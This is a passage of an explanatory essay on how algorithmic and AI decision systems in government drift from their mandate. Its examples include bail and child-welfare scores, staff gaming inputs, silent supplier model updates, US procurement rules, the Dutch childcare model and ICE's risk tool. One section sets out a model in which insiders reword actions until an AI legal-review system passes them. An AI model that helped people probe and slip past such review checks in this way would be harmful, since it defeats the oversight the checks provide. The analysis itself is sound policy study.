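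Something like selective adherence appears in real bail decisions in Kentucky. In slides for an earlier version of the bail study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Individual judges may have treated the two groups differently, or judges in areas with more Black defendants may have overridden more recommendations for everyone. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends, so geography probably matters.

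### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff screen calls about possible child abuse and neglect. The tool uses public records to estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and displays the result as a score from 1 to 20. The call screener then decides whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, investigation is the default and only a supervisor can approve an exception.

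After the launch, a technical fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what each score should have been and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They were not simply ignoring the tool, since their behaviour had changed when it was introduced.

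Nobody had told the screeners which scores were wrong, so something else must have made them doubt the tool. They had heard or read the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history. Disagreement is useful when officials override more often where the advice is worse, and that depends on their seeing evidence that did not come through the system. A caseworker who knows Joan's file only from the AI agent's summary has nothing to check it against if it contains a mistake.

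A later study of the same office suggests that overrides can also make decisions fairer. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of screening decisions and interviewed the staff. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone, compared with 9% when screeners made the decisions. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong.

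The 20% figure is hypothetical, because the county did not let the tool decide alone, and it depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for an automatic investigation. A smaller racial gap also does not show that each decision was better, and the effect on accuracy was less clear. Still, the two studies are strong evidence against assuming that officials will simply follow the score they are shown.

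### Overrides that make decisions worse

Bail judges did much worse than Allegheny's screeners when they overrode an algorithm, according to Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because the court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to work around the missing outcomes for detained defendants.

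Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events, though the researchers call their evidence for these explanations only suggestive.

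The contrast with Allegheny may be due to the kind of error. The fault in the county's tool produced wrong scores that officials could detect from the rest of the record, whereas a bail judge has to improve on a tool that is working normally. The contrast may also reflect how much each official knew about the case. In either setting, a rule that simply encouraged more overrides would be a mistake, because most of the bail judges would have done better to override less.

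However, a judge can be right to depart from an accurate prediction, because accuracy is only part of the judge's mandate. If the law requires the least restrictive conditions that will protect the public, a small risk may not justify detention, even if the algorithm estimates that risk accurately.

### What happens to the time a system saves

Joan's caseworker had 36 hours a week for 30 files. A quick pass took an hour and a full reading took two, so if he gave every file at least a quick pass, he could read only six in full. If a summary from the AI agent cuts the quick pass to half an hour, 30 quick passes take 15 hours. Each full reading then takes an extra hour and a half, so he can use the remaining 21 hours to read 14 files in full, more than twice as many as before.

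His manager may see the saving and raise the quota.

| Weekly quota | Files he can read in full | Share of claims read in full |
|---|---|---|
| 30, before the system | 6 | 20% |
| 30, with the system | 14 | 47% |
| 54, with the system | 6 | 11% |
| 72, with the system | 0 | 0% |

An official with 54 claims to decide reads as many files in full as he did before the AI system arrived, but a claimant's chance of a full reading has almost halved. With 72 claims, he has time only to approve summaries. He might trust the system no more than he did in its first month, and an experiment on automation bias would not detect the change in how he uses it. Time pressure can also lead an official to ignore the system if he finds it slow to consult and can close familiar kinds of claims faster without it.

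Training officials to be sceptical may achieve little by itself, because accepting a recommendation is a convenient shortcut for the overloaded frontline staff Lipsky described.

### Learning what moves the score

Officials who cannot easily override a system can change what they put into it. Colombia used a score based on household interviews to decide who was poor enough for social programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover plotted how many households received each score over time. When local officials obtained the formula, a sharp break appeared at the eligibility threshold, with too many households just on the qualifying side. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were manipulating scores to win goodwill.

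Staff can do the same for kinder reasons, or without fully realizing it. Suppose caseworkers in Joan's office enter the number of bad days from letters that often give a range, such as "14 to 18". The system recommends an award for 16 or more. At first the caseworkers enter the middle of the range. After a few months they know that 15 leads to a refusal and an unhappy telephone call, and they begin to enter 16 whenever the range includes it. If there are 100 claimants at each number from 11 to 20, and staff move everyone at 14 and 15 up to 16, the number who qualify rises from 500 to 700.

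The threshold and the software haven't changed, and the caseworkers accept every recommendation, so an auditor who looked only for overrides would see perfect compliance. It is less clear whether the office has drifted, since the statute's test is whether someone can work reliably, and some of those 200 people surely cannot. Their awards may be closer to the mandate than refusals would have been. But the record now misstates the evidence, and anyone who later uses it to set a new threshold or train a new system will treat the adjusted evidence as fact.

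The habit can harm claimants too. A caseworker who is short of time may learn that leaving a field blank produces a quick recommendation to refuse the claim, while entering an ambiguous letter sends the file back to him for review.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before they had worked with the system and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

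That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors within months. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in patients or a heavier workload may account for some of it. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing a relative's letter. But a benefits office could face the same problem when its AI agent is out of service. The problem would be more serious if staff must check the agent's work, because people learn to find what a summary has left out by reading many whole files.

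New staff who have only read the AI agent's summaries may not know what the full files can add. A caseworker who read files for ten years before the agent arrived may lose some of his speed, but he knows that relatives' letters exist and why they can be useful. As experienced staff leave, an office could lose its capacity to check the agent's work without any individual getting worse at the job.

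### Officials who work with language models

There is little direct evidence on how officials' use of language models changes over time. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on language models, for three months. It reported in 2025 that users estimated they saved 26 minutes a day. These estimates do not show whether users checked the output, or whether they would still be checking it a year later.

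Hill discusses a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers' confidence in generative AI was associated with how much critical thinking they reported doing. He points out that such a survey does not establish that AI caused any decline in their thinking. People may check less because they trust the tool, or because they give it easier tasks that need less checking. He also cites a 2024 review of experiments, which found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. A human check is therefore less certain to help than is assumed in many procedures, though the results varied by task.

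His own contribution is a theoretical concept, "qualification attrition", which is the loss of assumptions, uncertainties and dissent as analysis passes from one contributor to the next before someone approves a decision. Even when each contributor does a competent job, the approval can rest on too little information. He has senior managers in mind, but a caseworker who approves a claim is in a similar position. Joan's consultant writes "between 14 and 18 bad days, hard to predict", the AI agent's summary gives "around 16", and the caseworker approves or refuses the claim based on that number. A summary of any length can keep or obscure the qualification, so shortening is not the cause.

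Results from risk scores may not carry over to summaries written by language models. An official who sees a score of "14" knows that it is a prediction and that he has not yet read about the case, but a fluent summary reads like the case itself. The older experiments showed participants the contradictory evidence and observed what they did with it, whereas a language model's summary may determine which evidence an official sees. This would probably make errors of omission more common, but researchers need to test that inference with working officials over months.

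### Why 5% can mean anything

Departments often watch the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, to judge whether people are still in control. Suppose staff override 5% of an AI agent's recommendations on 1,000 claims, each of which should end in either an award or a refusal. The three offices below would all report that figure.

| | Good system, attentive staff | Fair system, fairly attentive staff | Poor system, random overrides |
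|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 70 | 230 |

In the third office, staff make matters worse. Had they approved everything, 200 decisions would have been wrong instead of 230.

The rate combines three quantities. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that staff override and f the share of right ones that they override, then

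override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f.

Disagreement is useful when staff override wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones. In Allegheny County, staff overrode the scores more often when they were wrong, whereas most of the bail judges overrode wrong and correct recommendations at about the same rate. Neither rate can be worked out from a single overall override rate, and a change in the overall rate is also hard to interpret. A fall from 10% to 5% could mean that the supplier has fixed a fault, that staff have tired of checking, or that a new rule requires a supervisor's signature. A rise could mean that staff have found a problem or, as in Kentucky, that they have gone back to their old habits.

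Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew because a technical fault had left them with both the displayed score and the correct one. An ordinary office has only the decisions, and Joan's refusal would look like any other case where the official's decision matched the system's recommendation.

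## How suppliers, retraining and new data change a system

An AI system's results can change even when the officials who use it work as before. Suppose that when Joan Pritchard's department authorised its AI agent, it recorded how often the summaries mentioned relatives' letters. If the figure is half that baseline nine months later, the department can tell that something has changed, but not why. There are four likely causes, and different people can notice each one.

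| Cause | What happens | Who usually knows first | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | The supplier swaps or updates the model | The model's developer | The department, before caseworkers rely on the new version |
| Retraining | The system learns new rules from newer records | The team that runs the training | The department, with its lawyers and privacy officers |
| Data drift | Different claims arrive, or the same facts come to mean something else | Caseworkers, if anyone | Nobody can approve the change itself, but the department has to decide whether the system still suits the claims |
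| Feedback | The system's decisions shape the records it later learns from | Often nobody | Whoever allows those records into the training data |

### New models under old names

A department rarely runs a large language model on its own computers. Its software usually sends text to the developer through an application programming interface (API) and specifies which model to use. Some model names refer to one fixed version, while others are labels that the developer can move to a newer version. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to software developers as "chat-latest", according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. Software that uses this kind of label can get a different model from one month to the next without any change to its own code.

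Version pinning, which means asking for a fixed version of a model by name, protects a department from small updates as well as large ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes an update that gave the model a more natural style and fewer long bulleted lists without changing its name. Most users would welcome that, but if Joan's caseworker is used to seeing a list of every document in the file, he may not notice that a smoother paragraph mentions only some of them.

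A pinned version lasts only until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates the removal of GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, the company's own application, to 11 March 2026, four months after the model's release. Software could still reach it through the API. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced a newer model. The Decoder reports notice periods of 90 days for a model called o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

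OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that the ChatGPT workspaces of paying organisations move to the newest models automatically, so a department that does nothing gets the new model. Organisations can switch on some older models for a limited period. Conversations that began with a retired model continue with its successor, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that the outputs may differ. A long-running case would then pass to a new model partway through, as in the takeover experiments with trading agents.

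Pinning covers only the model. The summary that Joan's caseworker reads also depends on the model's written instructions, the search tool that picks pages for it and the filters that check its output. The supplier can change any of these and still truthfully report that the model is the same. Pinning also preserves the model's faults. If the pinned version tends to skip relatives' letters and a later one does not, claimants continue to lose out until the department switches.

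No public agency appears to have published a comparison of its decisions before and after a supplier's update. The best-known replacement in government was started by the customer, when the US government ordered all federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense over how the department could use the company's model. The change came from the top of the chain and everyone affected knew about it, but an order to remove one model does not settle how its replacement should behave, so each office that switched would have needed a new baseline.

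### What US agencies can ask of suppliers

The main US federal rule on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Several provisions of the memorandum, usually cited as M-25-22, concern a change of model, and some are more binding than others.

| Provision | Force |
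|---|---|
| The contract lets the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter | Required |
| The agency uses test data it has defined itself for independent evaluations | Required |
| The vendor cannot see that test data, which resembles the real cases | Recommended |
| The vendor meets performance standards before it deploys a new version, or goes back to the old version if the new one fails them | Encouraged |
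| The vendor gives notice before it adds new AI features or components | For agencies to consider, where relevant |

The provisions that deal most directly with unannounced updates are the weakest. An agency could meet every requirement in the memorandum and still learn of a model change only through its own quarterly test. If the vendor switched models the day after a test, and the department decided 1,000 claims a week, the new model would prepare about 13,000 files before the next test.

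M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts after that date. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, so the rules may not cover an AI feature that arrives in a routine update to office software. But OMB thinks the rules would probably cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI.

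OMB has since issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, as a complement to M-25-22. It mainly concerns political neutrality and accuracy in language models, but a footnote advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI components to a model under contract. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The OECD's policy database still listed M-25-22 in July 2026, as *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

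Firmer terms may come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use. In its draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, GSA asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a successor model alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. In June, GSA published a revised clause for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

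Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the proposed rules would require a contractor to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and also to provide a period of parallel access. The contractor would have seven days to report any change that makes outputs noticeably more biased, less truthful or less safe. The seven days would start when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that never tests for problems would have little to report. Notice also gives a department less control than a consent requirement would, since a department that did not respond within 30 days would presumably get the new model anyway.

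Contractors object that they may not know about a change themselves. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the four roles in the revised clause, which are training the model, hosting it, configuring it for a particular use and delivering the finished product. One company may fill several roles, but the government often contracts with a firm that did not build the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms lack the technical access and bargaining power to make a developer comply. The association wants GSA to excuse a contractor when the developer refuses to cooperate.

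The association represents firms that would bear the liability, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. But OMB concedes much the same point in M-26-04, noting that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help. Excusing the contractor would be fair to the contractor, but then no one in the chain would have a duty to report the change to the department. GSA also asked for comments on whether the clause deals adequately with foreign control of models, where changes could covertly affect decisions "without changing the contracting entity".

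### Retraining and the Dutch childcare model

Retraining replaces a system's learned rules with new ones learned from a new set of examples. M-25-22 requires contracts to forbid vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. When a public body trains its own model, approval depends on its internal checks alone.

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office handled childcare benefit for about 583,000 households, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications an official should check by hand. Such a model learns from past applications that turned out to be correct or incorrect, and gives a new application a higher score the more it resembles the incorrect ones. The official then reviewed the selected application, and the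 office paid the amount claimed or a corrected one.

Nationality entered the model through two indicators. One recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. The other recorded the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the Dutch government issues when it registers a person. Someone who moved to the Netherlands at 30 has a much newer number than someone born there 30 years ago, so deleting the nationality field would have left some of the same information in the model. When the government explained the model to parliament in 2021, it did not explicitly discuss the second indicator. It informed the data protection authority about that indicator in April 2022.

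Training data can make a group look riskier even when its members make no more mistakes than anyone else. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 100 applications in each group contain an error. Officials check 100 Dutch files and 300 non-Dutch files, chosen at random within each group, and find errors in 10 of the Dutch files and 30 of the non-Dutch files. If the training data includes only the checked files, the error rate is 10% in both groups. If it includes every application and counts the unchecked ones as correct, the rates become 1% and 3% solely because officials checked more non-Dutch files, and the model treats non-Dutch parents as three times as risky.

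The case against the Dutch model does not depend on this mechanism. In July 2020 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In its 2021 penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million, partly for conduct outside the model. For example, the benefits office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file without a legal basis from at least January 2016 to June 2020.

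The office approved the model very late. It stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. In July 2020 its managers shut the model down for good because it did not comply with European data protection law. Their assessment of its privacy risks had been inadequate, and they did not adopt a completed one until March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

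The model caused only part of the childcare benefits scandal. It directly affected which parents officials checked manually, and which had to wait for payment during the check. The most ruinous demands came from how the tax authority enforced the law. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could have to repay an entire year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019. Parents picked at random for a check would have faced the same rules. The authority also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency.

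The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the authority also added the model's risk scores to other investigations, including some by its anti-fraud team. A harsh policy does more damage to a group that officials check more often. Suppose one check in 20 leads to a ruinous demand. If officials check 100 families in one group and 300 in another of the same size, five families in the first group and 15 in the second face ruinous demands. A fairer model would even out those numbers, and a milder policy would reduce both.

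### When the cases change

Data drift can alter a system's results while its software and training stay exactly the same. Suppose the AI agent in Joan's office reads typed letters correctly 95% of the time and handwritten ones 70% of the time. When the department authorised it, one letter in ten was handwritten, so its overall accuracy was

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

The ministry then encourages claimants to send statements from relatives, and four letters in ten arrive handwritten. Accuracy falls to

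0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

The agent reads each kind of letter as accurately as before, but it now receives more handwritten letters, which it reads badly. Most of the extra errors affect the people who send them.

The meaning of a fact can change as well. Suppose that when the department set its threshold, 80% of claimants with 16 bad days a month could not work reliably. A new drug then makes those days milder, and the share falls to 60%. Consultants still enter 16 on the form and the system still recommends an award, but more of its recommendations are now wrong. Statistical tests on the incoming forms would find nothing unusual, because the forms have not changed. To detect the problem, the department would have to investigate how claimants were managing.

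Sometimes a department causes data drift by applying a system to a wider range of cases. Robodebt's planners did this when they took a warning sign used for the most suspicious files and applied it to hundreds of thousands of others.

Caseworkers are most likely to notice that more letters are handwritten, since they see the letters and talk to claimants. The supplier may not be able to see the change. Letson and colleagues report that GSA's proposed clause would require automated controls that stop the contractor's staff from viewing government data. That would protect claimants' privacy, but it would also stop the supplier from reading the letters. The department therefore can't leave this monitoring to the contract. It also has to decide how to respond to the change, since an authorisation based on one mix of claims is weak evidence of how the system will handle another.

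### When a system creates its own evidence

A feedback loop begins when a system's decisions determine which facts officials record, and those records guide its next decisions. Police forces have had this problem with software that predicts where crime will happen and sends patrols there. Officers can record only the incidents they see, so a district with more patrols produces more records.

Take two districts with the same amount of crime. Past records show 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol logs one incident wherever it goes. After 100 days the first district has 160 records and the second still has 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to

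160 ÷ 200 = 80%.

After 1,000 days it would be about 96%. The software gets no data showing that the second district has as much crime, because it never sends officers there. The original difference may have come from where officers happened to patrol years earlier.

The result depends on how the software uses the records. If it chose where to send the patrol at random, with each district's chance proportional to its past records, the first district would get 60% of the visits at the start. On average, its share would neither grow nor fall towards the true figure of 50%.

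In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur and to show that police can return to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. They also found that crime reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. If residents of each district in the example above also report one incident a day, the first district has 260 records after 100 days and the second has 140. The first district's share is then 65%, which is much closer to the truth than the 80% it reaches without those reports, but further from it than at the start.

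Their remedy changes the data that goes into the software but not the software itself. It gives an incident less weight the more likely the patrol was to be there to find it. Suppose a patrol spends 60 days in the first district and 40 in the second, and logs one incident each day. Dividing each district's count by the share of days spent there gives 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, which correctly shows equal crime. The correction fails if the patrol never visits the second district, because there are then no incidents from it to reweight.

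The proof concerns a simplified model of policing, and real forces also respond to emergencies and move officers for other reasons. However, there is some evidence from PredPol, a widely used commercial program. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol would mark predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The chapter adds that the resulting arrests become training data, which increases over-policing in the same places.

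A benefits office can create a similar loop. Suppose the system wrongly recommends refusing 100 claimants with conditions like Joan's, and caseworkers agree. Ten appeal and win. The other 90 are too ill or too discouraged to appeal, so the department records their refusals as correct. When the supplier retrains the system on those records, it learns from 90 wrong refusals and only ten corrections. If the department then tests the new version on the same 100 files and it refuses every one, its measured accuracy will be 90%, although all 100 decisions are wrong.

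## When the principal changes or stops checking

Drift can start with the principals, even when their delegates carry on exactly as before. An election can bring in a government with different aims from the coalition that passed the law, and ministers or committees can stop checking what their delegates do.

### Coalitional drift

In a 1989 comment on the work of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that lawmakers have to worry about their successors as well as their officials. A later government can use appointments, budgets and instructions to change how an agency applies a law without amending the law itself. Political scientists call this coalitional drift.

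Shielding an agency from future politicians gives its officials more freedom. Suppose a law sets the strictness of a sickness benefit at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Officials whom ministers cannot control would run it at 5 under any government, a drift of 1. Officials who obey the minister would run it at 4 under the government that passed the law and at 7 under a successor that prefers 7, a drift of 3. If the successor has a one-in-four chance of taking office, the obedient officials drift less on average (0.75 against 1), but if the chance is one in two, they drift more (1.5 against 1). Lawmakers who expect to lose power therefore have a reason to limit ministers' control over the agency, even if its officials then drift somewhat from the law.

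Coalitional drift is not always delegation drift. If a new minister tells an office to be stricter and the statute allows the stricter reading, the office is following an approved change, because her lawful instructions are part of the mandate.

### Peterson's model of an inherited approval process

Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that AI could make an inherited bureaucracy easier to abuse. A government can't defend a legal decision by pointing to a language model's uncertain output, so it adds thresholds, standard reasons, records and checks against the law. These make decisions easier to review, but they also let insiders learn which decisions will pass review.

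Peterson's formal model, published in April 2026, has three stages. First, governments set safeguards, such as limits on how many proposals a politician can submit for review, separation between reviewers and the people who carry out policy, and quick remedies. Under pressure to modernise, institutions then choose how much work to send through AI-assisted review (its scale) and how far to standardise that review (its codification). Finally, a new executive inherits the system. This executive is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic.

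Some government actions are clearly lawful, some clearly unlawful and others contested. The review process passes or flags each one, and Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the alignment surface. An autocrat can break the law openly and risk detection, or search the contested actions for harmful ones that pass.

Suppose Joan Pritchard's ministry uses a language model to check every change to its guidance against the statute. The system flags a draft that excludes relatives' letters. The minister's staff reword it to say that caseworkers may read the letters when they have time. The new draft passes, even though caseworkers with thirty files a week would rarely have time to read them.

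In the simplest version of the model, the chance that at least one such attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − ρψ)^(N × M),

where ρ is the chance that an attempt passes review and could do serious damage, ψ is the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter, N is the number of decision points and M is the number of attempts at each. With invented values of 2% for ρ and 50% for ψ, each attempt has a 1% chance. Ten attempts at each of five decision points give a total chance of about 40%, and at 20 decision points it is about 87%.

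Peterson's threshold is the point at which this chance reaches the level a society considers dangerous. If that level is 50%, the example reaches it with seven decision points. A rule allowing only three attempts at each point would raise the threshold to 23, and quicker remedies that halved ψ would raise it to 14.

More codification can reduce total risk at first and later increase it. Early records and rules make open abuse much harder to hide, but later ones deter less. More uniform review also makes quiet abuse easier, because wording that passes in one office will probably pass in another. The next table uses invented figures for an autocratic successor. The last column is 1 − (1 − open)(1 − quiet).

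| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Low | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Medium | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| High | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Full | 13% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lowest at medium codification and rises again beyond it. One objection is that clearer rules also settle contested cases, which leaves an autocrat less to exploit. Peterson accepts that this reversal may disappear if the rules settle enough cases. He also divides codification into auditability, which lets overseers see what officials did, and standardisation, which makes the boundary predictable to insiders. In the model, auditability never raises the risk and standardisation never lowers it, so the danger comes from reforms that increase both at once.

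Codification tends to increase with scale. Suppose a department has enough staff to review 100 claims a week. If it sends 200 claims a week through the AI system, staff can review half, but if it sends 1,000, they can review only one in ten. The department has to use fixed rules for the rest. The savings come quickly, while safeguards may need new laws, independent staff and money, so a budget crisis can push a government past the threshold before the safeguards exist.

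After the crisis, a democratic government may find the system hard to dismantle because it has built services around the system and wants to keep the records that make decisions reviewable. It can make the review harder for insiders to predict, but it will stop making repairs when the next one no longer seems worthwhile, possibly before the risk has fallen back below the threshold.

Peterson does not estimate any of the quantities in this formal argument from real governments, and the results depend on assumptions such as the diminishing deterrence of open abuse. The autocrat in the model wants to escape constitutional limits, a much more extreme aim than a minister's wish to make fewer awards. The model also treats decision points as independent, although agencies that share software may share its weaknesses, and it leaves out officials who refuse, leak or blow the whistle. Peterson does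 make testable predictions. For example, after a change of government, publicly contested actions should clear official procedures more often where AI review is broad, standardised and open to repeated attempts.

### The immigration agency's risk tool

An older US system, the automated Risk Classification Assessment, allows a rough test. According to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since 2012 to recommend whether people it has arrested and wants to deport should be detained or released while their cases proceed. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) traces the idea to a 2009 ICE study, when the Obama administration said it wanted to limit detention to people who really needed to be detained.

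The tool rated each person's flight risk and danger to the public. It could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor, and ICE officers made the final decision. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and in June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release even for people at the lowest risk. After that, it could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

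In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an ICE spokesperson confirmed that the tool lost its release option in 2017 but said it could still make recommendations on bond. The political scientist David Hausman, who analysed ICE's records for a lawsuit, thought bond recommendations appeared to have ended around 2015.

The lawsuit concerned ICE's New York office. The table shows the figures from Hausman's sworn declaration, which the New York Civil Liberties Union filed with the court (NYCLU 2020). "Low-risk" means the tool rated a person low for both flight risk and danger.

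| Final decision in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: release | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low-risk cases: release | 40% | 3% |
| Low-risk cases: bond | 7% | 1% |
| Low-risk cases: detention without bond | 53% | 96% |

These figures also reflect everything else that changed in 2017, such as whom ICE arrested and what managers told officers. To isolate the tool's effect, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden removal of its release option. He found that removing the option roughly halved releases, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before. When they ordered a release against its advice, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

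The law still allowed officers to release people, but far fewer did so once the tool stopped recommending it. In New York, releases without bond fell by about 90%, so the change to the tool probably explains only part of the drop.

Officers had also weakened the original policy. Before June 2017, the New York office was already detaining people without bond in more than half of its low-risk cases. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers' punitive use of detention defeated top-down attempts at reform. They also found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer categories of people over time. Detention practice and the tool's recommendations were therefore already departing from the Obama administration's stated purpose before its successor abandoned it.

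### Drift or an authorised change

The 2017 edit reversed the tool's original purpose, much like coalitional drift. But that purpose came from an administration rather than a statute, so the next administration could drop it without a vote in Congress.

Under immigration law, the government may hold people whose detention is not mandatory, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditional parole. The regulations allow an officer to release someone who shows that he is not a danger and is likely to attend future hearings. This discretion means a stricter administration can lawfully release fewer people, but ICE did not dispute in the lawsuit that its officers had to consider each person individually.

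The plaintiffs claimed that the New York office had stopped doing so. ICE denied having a no-release policy and said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. Hellerstein (2020), the federal judge in *Velesaca v. Decker*, rejected this explanation because ICE had not shown that the share of such people changed sharply around 2017. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply practices stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. He noted that an agency may change its policy only if it acknowledges and explains the change.

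On that reasoning, the edit to the tool could have been an authorised change of policy, while the near-automatic refusals were delegation drift. They broke a legal requirement that ICE accepted, and nobody had openly approved them. But the finding was preliminary. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) settled the disputed claims by compromise, so the court never reached a final judgment on whether the policy existed.

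The practice was hard to reverse. In December 2020, more than eight months after the judge's order, NYCLU told the court that an ICE witness had testified that the agency was still using the June 2017 version of the tool. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports that lawyers later told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. President Biden was in office for most of that period, so Trump's preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Newsday reports that Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by the Bronx Defenders, who represented the plaintiffs, adds that the court extended its monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

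Parts of this history fit Peterson's argument. One edit to a shared tool affected decisions by many officers, and the government cited the tool in court as part of its evidence that officers were still using discretion. But ICE could change the tool itself, so it did not have to search for actions that would pass review. The case also shows the value of auditability, since Hausman used the agency's own records to measure the change. NYCLU had to sue for those records under the freedom of information law.

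### Overseers who choose not to look

Other overseers have the power to demand such records but don't use it. Schillemans and Busuioc call this forum drift. They argue that studies of accountability repeatedly find overseers who choose not to hold the delegate to account. This is hard to reconcile with principal-agent theory, in which principals want control and lack only the information or means to exercise it. Even a large penalty does not deter a delegate who knows that nobody will check.

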